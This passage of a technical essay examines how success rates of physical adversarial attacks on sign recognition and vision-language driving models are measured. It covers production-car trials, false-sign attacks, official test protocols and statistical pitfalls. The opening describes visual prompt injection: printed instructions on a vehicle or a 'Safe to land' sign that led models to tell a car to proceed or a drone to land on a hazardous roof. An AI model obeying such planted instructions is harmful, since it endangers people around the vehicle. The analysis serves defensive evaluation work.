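The control matters because these models can give different answers to the same picture. InternVL's output was to proceed in about one photograph in six without any attack, so the instruction on the vehicle ahead raised its error rate by 37 percentage points, not 54. The control photographs did not include the objects that carried the printed instructions. A control with a blank sheet or harmless words in the same place would have shown how much of the effect came from the instruction itself.

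*CHAI* describes a successful attack as one that makes the car move forward and collide, but its percentages come from the models' answers to photographs. One GPT-4o answer acknowledged that moving forward could cause a collision but still told the car to proceed. This is strong evidence of a bad decision, but it doesn't measure how often the car would have hit the obstacle. A car that queries the model again every few centimetres might stop at the first "stop" answer, or might already be too close.

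The Decoder's news report on the study has a headline, *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, that goes beyond what the experiments showed. The physical trials used a small robot, and the pedestrian examples were existing street photographs with the instructions added digitally. The study's only closed-loop test was a simulated drone landing. The drone always chose the safer roof when there was no attack, but headed for the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign reading "Safe to land".

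## Testing cars that are on sale

Because the software in a car on sale is closed, outside testers can't read its camera frames, detections or confidence scores and have to go by what appears on the dashboard. They therefore get one result from each drive past a sign and can't measure a per-frame rate.

Closed software also limits how testers design the attack. They build the pattern to fool a detector that anyone can download and hope it fools the car's detector too, which is called a *transfer attack*. If the attack fails, the car may be robust, or the pattern may have been built for the wrong detector.

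### What counts as a result

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* tested four production cars and found that their dashboards don't generally show detections as they happen. The three cars that could display speed limits showed a new limit only once the car was halfway past the sign. One car that could display stop signs kept the symbol on until it had passed the sign.

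They therefore scored attacks by what the car showed the driver at the time the driver needed it. A hiding attack failed if the car displayed the stop sign before passing it, or was displaying the new speed limit as it passed the speed limit sign. Otherwise it succeeded.

Under this rule, a stop sign that appears late on the dashboard counts the same as one that appears early. Suppose a clean sign appears when the car is 40 metres away and an altered one only at 8 metres. The attack scores zero, although a car at 25 mph needs about 10 metres to stop even under hard braking. Testers can catch such delays by filming the dashboard and logging the car's position. This method wouldn't reveal late detection of speed limit signs, because these cars show a new limit at the same point however early they detect it.

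### Four cars on a rooftop

The cars were 2023 and 2024 models. The researchers listed five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), but their agreement with the manufacturers barred them from saying which four they tested or which result belongs to which car. As a result, nobody else can repeat the test on the car that was vulnerable or check whether a software update has since fixed the problem.

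The researchers worked on the roof of an empty parking structure on sunny afternoons, between 1 and 4 pm, and used a light meter to keep the light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. Each drive began about 50 metres from the sign, too far away for the car to detect an unaltered one, and continued past it at 5 mph, the structure's speed limit. The signs were a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. They were on the roof only temporarily, so no map would have included them, and map data can't explain why a car recognised an altered sign.

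The team reproduced three hiding attacks: Eykholt and colleagues' method, Zhao and colleagues' attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and FTE. They built each attack against two detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six altered versions of each sign. Car 1 could display only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 only speed limits, and Car 2 both. That made 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, with three drives for each.

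The table shows the number of drives, out of three, in which the attack succeeded:

| Attack | Built against | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, 25 mph | Car 3, 25 mph | Car 4, 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' method | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eykholt and colleagues' method | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | YOLO v5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
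| *Seeing isn't Believing* | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every car displayed the clean signs in all three drives. The attacks succeeded in 6 of 90 drives (6.67%), all against Car 2's stop-sign display. Eykholt and colleagues' method and Zhao and colleagues' attack each fooled that display in all three drives, so each succeeded in 3 of 30 drives overall. FTE succeeded in none. The attacks succeeded in 6 of the 36 drives with stop signs (17%) and in none of the 54 with speed-limit signs.

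The 6.67% is how often one of these attacks, picked at random, works on one of these displays, so it depends on the mix of cars and attacks. An attacker can try all six versions and keep the one that works. Against such an attacker, one of the five displays was completely vulnerable.

The original papers had reported much higher transfer rates between research detectors, averaging 51.6%, but these rates were evidently a poor guide to how well the attacks worked on these cars. The ranking also changed. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, and its designers had also reported fooling a production car of an unnamed model. Eykholt and colleagues' method had the lowest, 18.9%, but was one of the two that worked on Car 2.

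None of the three attacks had public code, so the failures may have come from poor reproductions. The researchers tested their versions on the detectors used in the original papers and got success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with the published 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. These results make poor reproduction less likely, but they don't fully test the patterns used on the cars, because the researchers had built some of those against different detectors.

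### How far the results reach

The researchers drove each combination only three times, so some of the 28 combinations without a success may work occasionally. An attack that works in 30% of drives would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The researchers thought a few more drives were unlikely to change such uniform results. They also limited the number because three drives for each of the two clean and twelve altered signs already took over two hours per car. They estimated that 30 drives each would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely.

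This is still more repetition than in earlier work. According to the same paper, two previous studies had tried sign attacks on production cars, each on a single model and with one attempt per attack.

The researchers estimated that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. I don't think this is a valid minimum, because they added up the sales of all five candidate brands, including the one they didn't test, and assumed that a single model represents every model its brand sells. A manufacturer may well use different cameras or software in different models.

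UC Irvine's announcement (2025) said sign recognition in "autonomously driven vehicles" could be made to miss real signs and detect false ones. But the team tested only attacks that hide signs on the cars, and its results for false signs came from research detectors.

### Whether memory protected the cars

The low success rate led the researchers to look for something in the cars that defeats hiding attacks. They parked each car, showed it a clean sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still responded to the sign after 60 seconds, but Car 1 no longer responded in any trial, even after 20 seconds.

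This experiment is the evidence for spatial memorisation. The researchers suggested that memorisation might be a major reason the attacks failed, because the car can store the sign if an attack stops working even briefly.

The stop-sign results fit this explanation poorly. Car 1 had no lasting memory and resisted all six attacks, while Car 2 had a lasting memory and was the only car that any attack fooled. Part of the reason may be the scoring rule, under which an attack fails if the stop sign appears on the dashboard at any time before the car passes it, whether or not the car remembers the sign afterwards. Car 1 may also have a memory too short for the experiment to detect, since the shortest gap tested was 20 seconds. But only two of the cars display stop signs, so a difference between their detectors could easily outweigh any effect of memory.

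### What 5 mph does to the result

At 30 frames a second, a car covers 50 metres in about 670 frames at 5 mph and 96 frames at 35 mph. If every frame is an independent chance of detection, and one detection is enough for the sign to appear on the dashboard, the difference is enormous:

| Attack | Success at 5 mph | Success at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a real sign in 99% of frames | 0.1% | 38% |
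| Creates a false sign in 1% of frames | 99.9% | 62% |

Slow driving makes a hiding attack harder and an appearing attack easier. The effect is smaller if the car needs a full second of detections to register a sign. The car then gets about 22 chances to register the sign at 5 mph and three at 35 mph. An attack with a 90% probability of hiding the sign each time would succeed in about 10% of drives at 5 mph and 73% at 35 mph.

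Real frames aren't independent, so these figures overstate the effect of the extra frames. At 5 mph the car moves only 7.5 cm between frames, so the detector will usually give the same result for consecutive frames. If the result depended only on distance, the extra frames would add almost nothing. The real effect is probably somewhere in between, because camera noise and small vibrations can change a borderline detection.

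Some of the 84 failed drives might therefore have succeeded at normal speed. The six successes are more impressive because the car was moving so slowly. In each, the drive took about 22 seconds and the stop sign never appeared on the dashboard. These attacks would probably also work at 35 mph, though nobody has published that test.

The test speed is more unrealistic for some signs than for others. Attentive drivers slow down for stop signs, so they also cover the last few metres slowly. But drivers normally pass a 25 mph sign at about 25 mph, so the camera records about 134 frames over 50 metres, a fifth as many as in the test.

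### Clearing the car's memory

If a car stores the signs it detects, a sign from one drive can change the result of the next. Three of the four cars still had a sign in memory after a minute, so waiting doesn't solve the problem. The car has to pass the sign's position before the sign is cleared from memory.

Suppose a tester drives towards a clean stop sign, stops short of it, reverses to the start and swaps in an altered sign. If the car has already stored a stop sign for that spot, it displays the stored sign on the next approach, and the tester records a failed hiding attack even if the detector missed the altered sign.

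With an appearing attack, the car's memory can instead inflate the success rate. If the car detects a false sign on the first approach and reverses to the start after each one, the dashboard could show the sign from memory on the next nine approaches, and the tester would then report ten successes out of ten based on one detection.

In the rooftop test, the driver went past the sign and circled back to the start each time. That should be enough for stop signs, but a speed limit normally stays on the dashboard after the car has passed the sign. If the display still shows 25 when the next drive begins, the tester can't tell whether the car has recognised the new sign. Driving past a sign with a different limit first would fix this.

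Testers can easily check whether the car's memory of a sign has cleared by taking the sign down and driving past the bare post. If the dashboard still shows the sign, the memory hasn't cleared. At the rooftop team's pace of roughly three minutes a drive, doing this after each of the 14 signs would add about 40 minutes per car.

### False signs in two production cars

Memory should help an appearing attack, since one brief detection may be enough. The rooftop team didn't test one on the cars, but *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports such a test of DiffSign on cars from two leading brands.

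One of the cars couldn't display stop signs, so the researchers mainly used a false 5 km/h speed limit. They also tried a false "Children Crossing" sign on another car. They tested on a sunny afternoon, with the pattern either directly ahead of the car or off to the side. They drove past ten times in each scenario, clearing the car's memory between passes. A person in the back seat watched the dashboard and the central screen, and counted a pass as a success if the false sign appeared.

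The overall success rate was 97%. The researchers don't give separate results for the two cars or say how many scenarios there were. They also don't give the driving speed, which matters because slow driving favours an appearing attack.

The account doesn't mention a control drive with a plain poster or a bare site. The choice of signs partly makes up for this, because a car is unlikely to display a 5 km/h limit by default, or to show "Children Crossing" by accident in nearly every pass. A control would still help show whether the cars responded to the design of the pattern or would accept almost anything round with a red border.

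If people also took the pattern for a real sign, the car's mistake would be less surprising. In a survey of 121 people for the same paper, 21% thought that a DiffSign image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an actual sign.

The 97% and 6.67% results come from tests that used different cars, signs and ways of making the pattern, so they don't establish that appearing attacks are far more dangerous to cars on the road. The gap is in the direction we would expect if memory has an effect, but these tests can't show how much of it comes from memory. Testing both kinds of attack on the same cars would show this.

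Searches up to October 2026 found no newer test of altered or false signs on production cars. Recent work has used research models instead. *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, from June 2026, put its infrared display in front of real signs but ran research classifiers on photographs of them. It included a control that tests on cars could copy. With the lights switched off, both classifiers identified the 30 km/h sign correctly in every image, so the display's hardware didn't cause the errors.

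### How official tests treat ordinary signs

Official tests of sign recognition use unaltered signs. In the European Union, new types of car need *intelligent speed assistance*, which shows the driver the speed limit and either warns about speeding or limits the car's speed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out how to test it. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, has its own test in its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (version 1.2, July 2026).

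| Test | Amount of driving | Light | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, specially placed signs | At least three different speed-limit signs | Day or night, no blinding sun | Correct limit for every sign, within 2 seconds of passing it |
| EU, road test | 400 km, at least 25% on each of three road types | At least 15% in darkness | Correct limit for 90% of the distance overall and 80% on each road type |
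| Euro NCAP, road test | At least 2,000 km in three to five countries | At least 10% at night | Over 80% by distance, and over 80% by event with a 10% allowance |

The EU test with placed signs is the closest to an attack test. An independent testing body chooses and places the signs, whose positions can't be in the car's map data. The car drives past in the centre of the lane, faster than the limit on the sign. Below 20 km/h, the timing rule changes to give the car up to 10 metres after the sign to show the limit. Driving past a 25 mph sign at 5 mph (8 km/h), as on the rooftop, would not meet the EU's speed condition.

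The regulation requires test signs to be of standard design, in standard positions, without damage or vandalism that materially affects how they look, and with nothing covering them. The driver must have a clear view of the sign for at least one second, and there can be no fog, heavy rain or snow that affects visibility. An altered sign would not meet these conditions, so it could not be used in the test. The introduction to the regulation mentions "vandalised" and "manipulated" signs as reasons why a system may be unsure of the limit, and leaves responsibility with the driver.

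The EU road test can be as short as 300 km if the result has settled. On a full 400 km route, a car may show the wrong limit for 40 km and still pass. It can also use maps as well as its camera, so a pass is weak evidence of how well the camera reads any particular sign. These details come from the 2021 text, and testers should check them against the European Commission's consolidated text dated September 2023.

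Euro NCAP has lengthened its test route, which covered only 100 km until 2025, according to its *On-road driving*. Testers now fit each car with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) to establish the true speed limit along the route. In each country, at least 60% of the driving must be on motorways or similar roads, and only 5% to 10% in towns.

Scoring by event as well as by distance makes individual signs matter more. A car that misses a sign applying for 500 metres of a 100 km drive loses half a percentage point by distance, but five points by event if the drive had 20 events. An event can be a change in the true limit or a change on the dashboard, so the car also loses points if the dashboard shows a new limit when the true limit hasn't changed. Normally the display has to change within two seconds of the true limit changing.

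A car that misses these marks can still be sold. Accuracy is worth four of the 40 points in this part of the rating. What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* reports that a car needs 80% to be eligible for five stars overall, which would make the threshold more important than four points alone would be.

Both accuracy tests cover speed limits but not stop signs, the only kind of sign that the rooftop attacks managed to hide. The tests are more relevant to false speed limits, against which maps may offer limited protection. The introduction to the EU regulation says that actual numerical signs should take precedence over any other information in the car, so a system that accepts a false 5 km/h sign as real might override a correct map. The regulation does limit the consequences, because speed assistance can slow the car by no more than 3 m/s² and the driver must be able to override it.

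A team with access to a test track could run the EU's placed-sign test with a clean sign, an altered sign and a bare post, repeating the drives in daylight and darkness. The car would pass each one at a realistic speed, and the two-second rule would define in advance what counts as a correct display.

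## Checking a published success rate

If a paper gives results by distance for both the clean and the altered sign, a reader can recalculate its success rate without repeating the experiment. Wang and colleagues published such results for their closed-loop study. The highest success rate among the earlier attacks they tested was 71.2%, but the detector missed the clean sign almost as often as the altered one.

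### The 71.2% rescored

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues adapted their sticker method, usually called RP2, to hide stop signs from the YOLO v2 detector. In their roadside test, Wang and colleagues filmed a rebuilt version of this attack and their own redesign of it.

The table shows how often YOLO v2 missed each sign. The paper gives detection rates for the clean sign, so the clean-sign column is 100% minus those rates. Averages marked "arithmetic" are calculated from the paper's figures and do not appear in it.

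| Distance | Clean sign missed | Original attack missed | Redesigned attack missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% | 36.1% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% | 65.8% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% | 88.0% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% | 100% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 25–45 m, four bands | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all nine bands | 66.4% (arithmetic) | 71.2% | 87.8% |
| Average from 5 to 20 m | 32.5% (arithmetic) | 33.1% | 84.6% |

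Across all nine bands, the original attack raised the miss rate by only 4.8 percentage points. *AdvScene* calls this difference the *attack gain* and calculates it separately for each group of views. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) had already proposed a score that accounts for baseline performance in each environmental condition.

The band between 4 and 5 metres adds 4.6 points to the 4.8-point average. The next band adds 1.1 points. In the two bands after that, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one, which subtracts a total of 0.9 points.

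From 5 to 20 metres, the paper's system-critical range for this detector, the gain is 0.6 points. At 25 mph a car needs about 10 metres to stop under hard braking, so only the bands from 10 to 20 metres matter. In those bands, the detector missed the altered sign in 44.6% of frames and the clean one in 48.7% (calculated). The attack is unlikely to have made the sign easier to detect. More likely, the two sets of recordings differed by a few points for other reasons.

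Between 5 and 20 metres, the redesigned attack raised the detector's miss rate by 52.1 percentage points over the clean sign. This gain may understate the attack's effect, because the detector missed the clean sign in 68.7% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, where no attack could add more than 31.3 points. Another measure is the share of the clean sign's detections that the attack removed. Between 10 and 15 metres, the attack cut the detection rate from 71.3% to 12.0%, a reduction of 83%, which approximates the conditional success rate.

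The same check changes how the study's other attacks rank. The attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* had the lowest published rate, 5.2% against Faster R-CNN. That detector found the clean sign in every frame, so the attack's gain is also 5.2 points, slightly more than for the attack rated at 71.2%. The entire gain comes from the farthest band. FTE was rated at 41.0% against YOLO v5, but the clean sign's average miss rate was 26.0%, so its gain was about 15 points (arithmetic).

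*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* lists the same RP2 rates out to 30 metres and averages them to 56.8%. The clean sign's average over those six bands works out to 49.6%. The published average falls from 71.2% to 56.8% to 33.1% as the range narrows, but the gain over the clean sign never exceeds about 7 points.

### How much evidence a video contains

Each rate in the table comes from at least 400 frames. That sounds like a lot of evidence, but frames from one drive are rarely independent. If any two frames from a drive have a correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ frames provide as much information about the average rate as this many independent ones:

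$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

This follows from a standard formula for the variance of an average, which *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses to plan studies in which human judges compare AI systems. With 400 frames and a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5, the effective number is 400/200.5, or about two. Filming longer doesn't help much, because the effective number for a single drive cannot exceed $1/\rho$.

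| Recording | $\rho$ = 0.01 | $\rho$ = 0.1 | $\rho$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drive, 400 frames | 80 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| One drive, 4,000 frames | 98 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Ten drives, 40 frames each | 288 | 82 | 20 |

The formula is only a guide. It treats all pairs of frames alike, although neighbouring frames usually resemble each other more than frames from opposite ends of the approach. Testers also can't estimate $\rho$ from one drive, because $\rho$ depends on how much the success rate varies between drives.

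An attack's success rate can vary widely between videos. In an early test of an appearing attack, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, and YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. If each frame independently had a 50% chance of success, nearly all 100-frame videos would score between 40% and 60%. The researchers found that the attack was sensitive to sticker size, surroundings and camera movement, so changes in the setup probably caused some of the spread.

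Wang and colleagues describe recording a video in each distance band, so each rate in the first table may rest on only a few independent observations. If so, chance could easily explain the differences of 3 to 5 points between the clean signs and the signs altered by the original attack. The redesigned attack's advantage is much more convincing because it appears in three neighbouring bands filmed separately. Two partial versions of the redesign also had higher miss rates than the clean sign between 5 and 20 metres, at 54.7% and 67.1%.

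### Exact intervals for small counts

When each trial is a separate drive, testers can calculate an exact 95% confidence interval from the number of successes. The interval excludes any true rate so low that the chance of getting at least that many successes would be under 2.5%, and any rate so high that the chance of getting that many or fewer would be under 2.5%.

The calculation is simplest when all trials have the same result. If all $n$ trials succeed, the lower limit is $0.025^{1/n}$. If none succeed, the upper limit is $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$. For example, 15 successes in 15 trials give a lower limit of 78%, and no successes in 10 trials give an upper limit of 31%.

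| Result | Where it occurred | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 15 | Stop-sign stickers in the original stationary test | 78% to 100% |
| 0 of 10 | Violations with an original attack at one speed | 0% to 31% |
| 4 of 10 | Violations with the redesigned FTE attack on YOLO v3 at 25 mph | 12% to 74% |
| 10 of 10 | Violations with the redesigned RP2 attack at 25 mph | 69% to 100% |
| 3 of 3 | Attack that hid the stop sign from a production car | 29% to 100% |
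| 0 of 3 | Attack that never worked on a production car | 0% to 71% |

These intervals assume that the trials are independent and represent the conditions of interest. The 15 photographs show one sign from 15 chosen positions, so the 78% lower limit may be too high for other positions or another print. The ten simulated drives share the same measured detection rates, so their interval doesn't include the uncertainty in the underlying video. Even so, the change from no violations to ten out of ten is far too large to be due to the random starting positions.

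*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* says that statistical significance can't be calculated for its individual combinations of car, sign and attack, because all three drives had the same result and the variance was zero. Zero variance rules out tests that divide by the standard deviation, but an exact confidence interval can still be calculated. For each of the 28 combinations in which the attack failed on all three drives, that interval includes true success rates as high as 71%.

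The overall result, 6 successes in 90 drives, has an interval of roughly 2.5% to 14% if every drive counts separately. But the six successes came from only 2 of the 30 combinations. Counting combinations instead gives an interval of 0.8% to 22%, which is a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty.

The clean sign's error rate needs a confidence interval too. *NaturalAE* (2020) photographed a printed clean stop sign in the same surroundings as its altered signs and reported no errors in 45 indoor photographs or in 45 outdoor ones. If the photographs were independent, the true error rate in each setting could still be up to 8%. The reported attack success rates for one altered sign were 57.78% indoors and 80.00% outdoors, so the detector's ordinary errors could explain only a small part of them.

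Ruling out a low success rate takes many trials. Kaur (2026) makes this calculation for safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a harmful output occurs 1% of the time, it takes 299 approximately independent trials to bring the chance of seeing none below 5%. For a car, that would mean 299 separate drives without a successful attack, not 299 frames from one drive. At the rooftop team's pace of three minutes a drive, this would take about 15 hours.

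### Comparing whole drives in pairs

Testers can avoid estimating the correlation between frames by calculating one rate per drive and measuring how much the rates vary. Suppose a team films a clean and an altered stop sign in five pairs of drives, one straight after the other, with 100 frames per drive. These invented results show how often the detector missed each sign:

| Pair | Clean sign missed | Altered sign missed | Difference |
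|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 95% | 60 points |
| 2 | 30% | 90% | 60 points |
| 3 | 20% | 85% | 65 points |
| 4 | 15% | 70% | 55 points |
| 5 | 0% | 60% | 60 points |
| Average | 20% | 80% | 60 points |

If the altered sign's 500 frames were independent, the 95% interval for its 80% average would be 76% to 83%. The five drives vary much more than independent frames would. Their standard deviation is 14.6 points, which gives a standard error of $14.6/\sqrt{5} = 6.5$ points. Multiplying by 2.78, the *t* value for five drives, gives a margin of 18 points, so the 95% interval is 62% to 98%.

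A *bootstrap* is another way to calculate the interval. The tester draws five drives at random from the original five, putting each one back before drawing the next, and averages their rates. The tester repeats this thousands of times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the averages. Here that gives 68% to 91%, which is too narrow because five drives can't represent the full range of possible drives. The method becomes more reliable with more drives, and it also works for scores such as the share of approaches in which a tracker registers the sign.

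When resampling to compute a confidence interval, the tester has to draw whole drives, because drawing individual frames would treat them as independent. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a study of AI models that predict video, had 27,000 trials from 704 videos. Drawing whole videos made its confidence intervals up to 2.12 times as wide as they would be if the trials were treated as independent. At that width, the 27,000 trials gave about as much precision as 6,000 independent ones (27,000 ÷ 2.12²).

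The tester should also analyse each clean drive together with its matching altered drive. *Prediction or Persistence?* pairs its models with their controls in this way, and *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) samples the same videos for every condition it compares. In the invented example, conditions that made the clean sign hard to detect did the same for the altered one, so the difference hardly varies from pair to pair. The interval for the 60-point gain is 56 to 64 points if the tester analyses the pairs, but 39 to 81 if they treat the ten drives as unrelated.

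Pairing doesn't remove variation that both drives share. If all five pairs used one print on one afternoon, the narrow interval describes only that print in that afternoon's light. Testers with data from several days or prints should also try resampling whole days or prints to see whether the interval widens.

### Choosing the best pattern or video

A confidence interval doesn't correct for the bias that arises when a team reports a result because it was high. Suppose ten patterns each have a true success rate of 50%, and a team tests each one in ten independent drives. The highest score will be 74% on average, with a 43% chance of being 80% or more. To get an unbiased rate, the team needs to test the chosen pattern again in new drives and count only those.

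The special FTE design that Wang and colleagues made for 25 mph is a small example. They marked it clearly as an exception in their table. But its one violation in ten runs could be due to chance, and only new runs could show that it was better than the design it replaced.

Choosing the best part of a video has a similar effect. *TPatch* (2024) tests a patch that takes effect only when triggered, and scores its real-world tests by the highest success rate in any 150 consecutive frames. By this measure, its hiding attack scored 100.0% and its attack that creates a false object scored 86.4%. These figures don't measure how the attacks performed over the rest of the video.

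For hiding attacks, even a clean sign could score 100% on this best-stretch measure. In the roadside test, YOLO v2 missed the clean sign all the way from 45 to 20 metres. A car at 18 km/h takes five seconds to cover that distance, so a camera recording 30 frames a second would capture 150 frames. This may not have affected TPatch's own result, because its farthest reported working range was only about 6 metres, but anyone using a best-stretch score should apply it to the clean sign too.

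Selection matters just as much for appearing attacks. The early sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues had success rates of 25% to 79% across videos, so quoting only the best video would have made it look about three times as successful as quoting only the worst. They published the range, so readers can see how unstable the attack was.

### What reproductions add

Another team that rebuilds an attack can get a different result if it uses a different printer, camera, detector version or method of making the pattern. A confidence interval from one experiment leaves out most of this variation.

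Reported success rates for RP2 stickers outdoors are similar. Eykholt and colleagues reported 63.5%, or 146 of 230 frames. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attack and got 61.0% in a similar setup, and *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reported 60.5%. Both reproductions came from overlapping teams at the University of California, Irvine, so they are weaker confirmation than results from two unrelated laboratories would be.

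The 61.0% success rate applies to distances from 0 to 30 feet (9.1 metres). Yet in the same team's roadside test, YOLO v2 missed the altered sign in only 41.8% of frames between 4 and 5 metres and 10.0% between 5 and 10 metres. Even if it had missed the sign in every frame closer than 4 metres, a steady approach from 30 feet would work out to at most 54%. The setup therefore seems to have mattered more than which team built the pattern. The paper doesn't explain the gap, which might come from uneven speed, a different print or different light.

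The success rate of the hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* varied much more, from the published 60.5% to 84.5% for the version rebuilt for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. The researchers thought such differences most likely came from the settings used to generate the patterns and the real-world data used to make them robust.

Wang and colleagues used sign images supplied by the original researchers instead of rebuilding the attack. In their roadside test, YOLO v3 missed this sign in an arithmetic average of 15.5% of frames between 4 and 25 metres. The average miss rate for the rebuilt version was 84.5% over the five distance bands from 0 to 25 metres. The studies may have used different versions of YOLO v3, but such a wide spread is a strong reason not to treat any one rate as a fixed property of the attack.

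*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* also used patterns supplied by the *Seeing isn't Believing* researchers, because no official code was available. It says its own code and all its generated patterns will be released, which would let other teams test the same design without guessing its settings.

Published recordings let other researchers score the same footage. Lu and colleagues, for example, obtained the original RP2 images and videos and ran two detectors on them. The print, light and camera path are the same for everyone who scores a recording, so any difference in the results must come from the software or the scoring.

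### What others need to rescore a test

Frame counts can reveal problems that percentages alone would hide. Eykholt and colleagues say they ran the same videos through YOLO v2 and Faster R-CNN, but for the outdoor sticker test they list 230 frames for YOLO v2 and 249 for Faster R-CNN. The attack on Faster R-CNN succeeded in 47 of 249 frames, or 18.9%. Dividing by 230 instead would give 20.4%, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion.

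The confidence thresholds differed much more. The paper gives a 10% threshold for its YOLO v2 experiments, while the Faster R-CNN software had a default of 80%. With a 10% threshold, the 18.9% would probably be even lower. The results tables also give no rate for the clean sign. This matters more for Faster R-CNN, with its much higher threshold, than for YOLO v2. In the later roadside test, YOLO v2 found a clean sign in every frame between 4 and 10 metres.

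*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises physical tests that present isolated successes or use frame-based success rates that don't allow fair comparisons. Its own tests use a blank screen and a patch of random noise as controls. For tests on signs, it would be most useful to release the video and a row of results for each frame, covering the altered sign, the clean sign and every control.

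The table shows how common choices affect the reported rate and what a paper has to state so that others can correct for them.

| Choice | Hiding attack | Appearing attack | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including distances at which the detector misses a clean sign | Raises the rate | Usually lowers it | Clean and altered results for each distance band |
| Counting frames after the sign has left the picture | Raises it | Lowers it | The rule for the first and last frame |
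| Leaving out frames with no detection | Lowers it | Raises it | Counts for every outcome, including no detection |
| Setting a higher confidence threshold | Raises it | Lowers it | The threshold for each detector and when the team chose it |
| Using a wider lens or a smaller input image | Usually raises it | Usually lowers it | Focal length in pixels, image size after resizing, and real sign size |
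| Slowing down near the sign | Raises it if the attack works best close up | Raises it if the attack works best close up | Speed, frame rate and the distance of each frame |
| Driving slowly in a car that remembers signs | Lowers it | Raises it | Speed, number of passes and how the team cleared the memory |
| Averaging frames when the car remembers signs | Usually raises it | Usually lowers it | Frame results in order and the result of each approach |
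| Comparing a printed sign only with a metal one | Usually raises it | Does not apply | Material, size and mounting, with results for a clean print |
| Counting a matching detection anywhere in the image | Lowers it | Raises it | How closely the detected box must match the sign |
| Testing only in light that suits the attack | Raises it | Raises it | Light on the sign, weather, time and exposure |
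| Quoting the best pattern, video or stretch | Raises it | Raises it | Every pattern and video tried, with its result |
| Treating frames as independent trials | Leaves it unchanged but makes the interval too narrow | Leaves it unchanged but makes the interval too narrow | Number of drives, days and prints, with the result of each drive |
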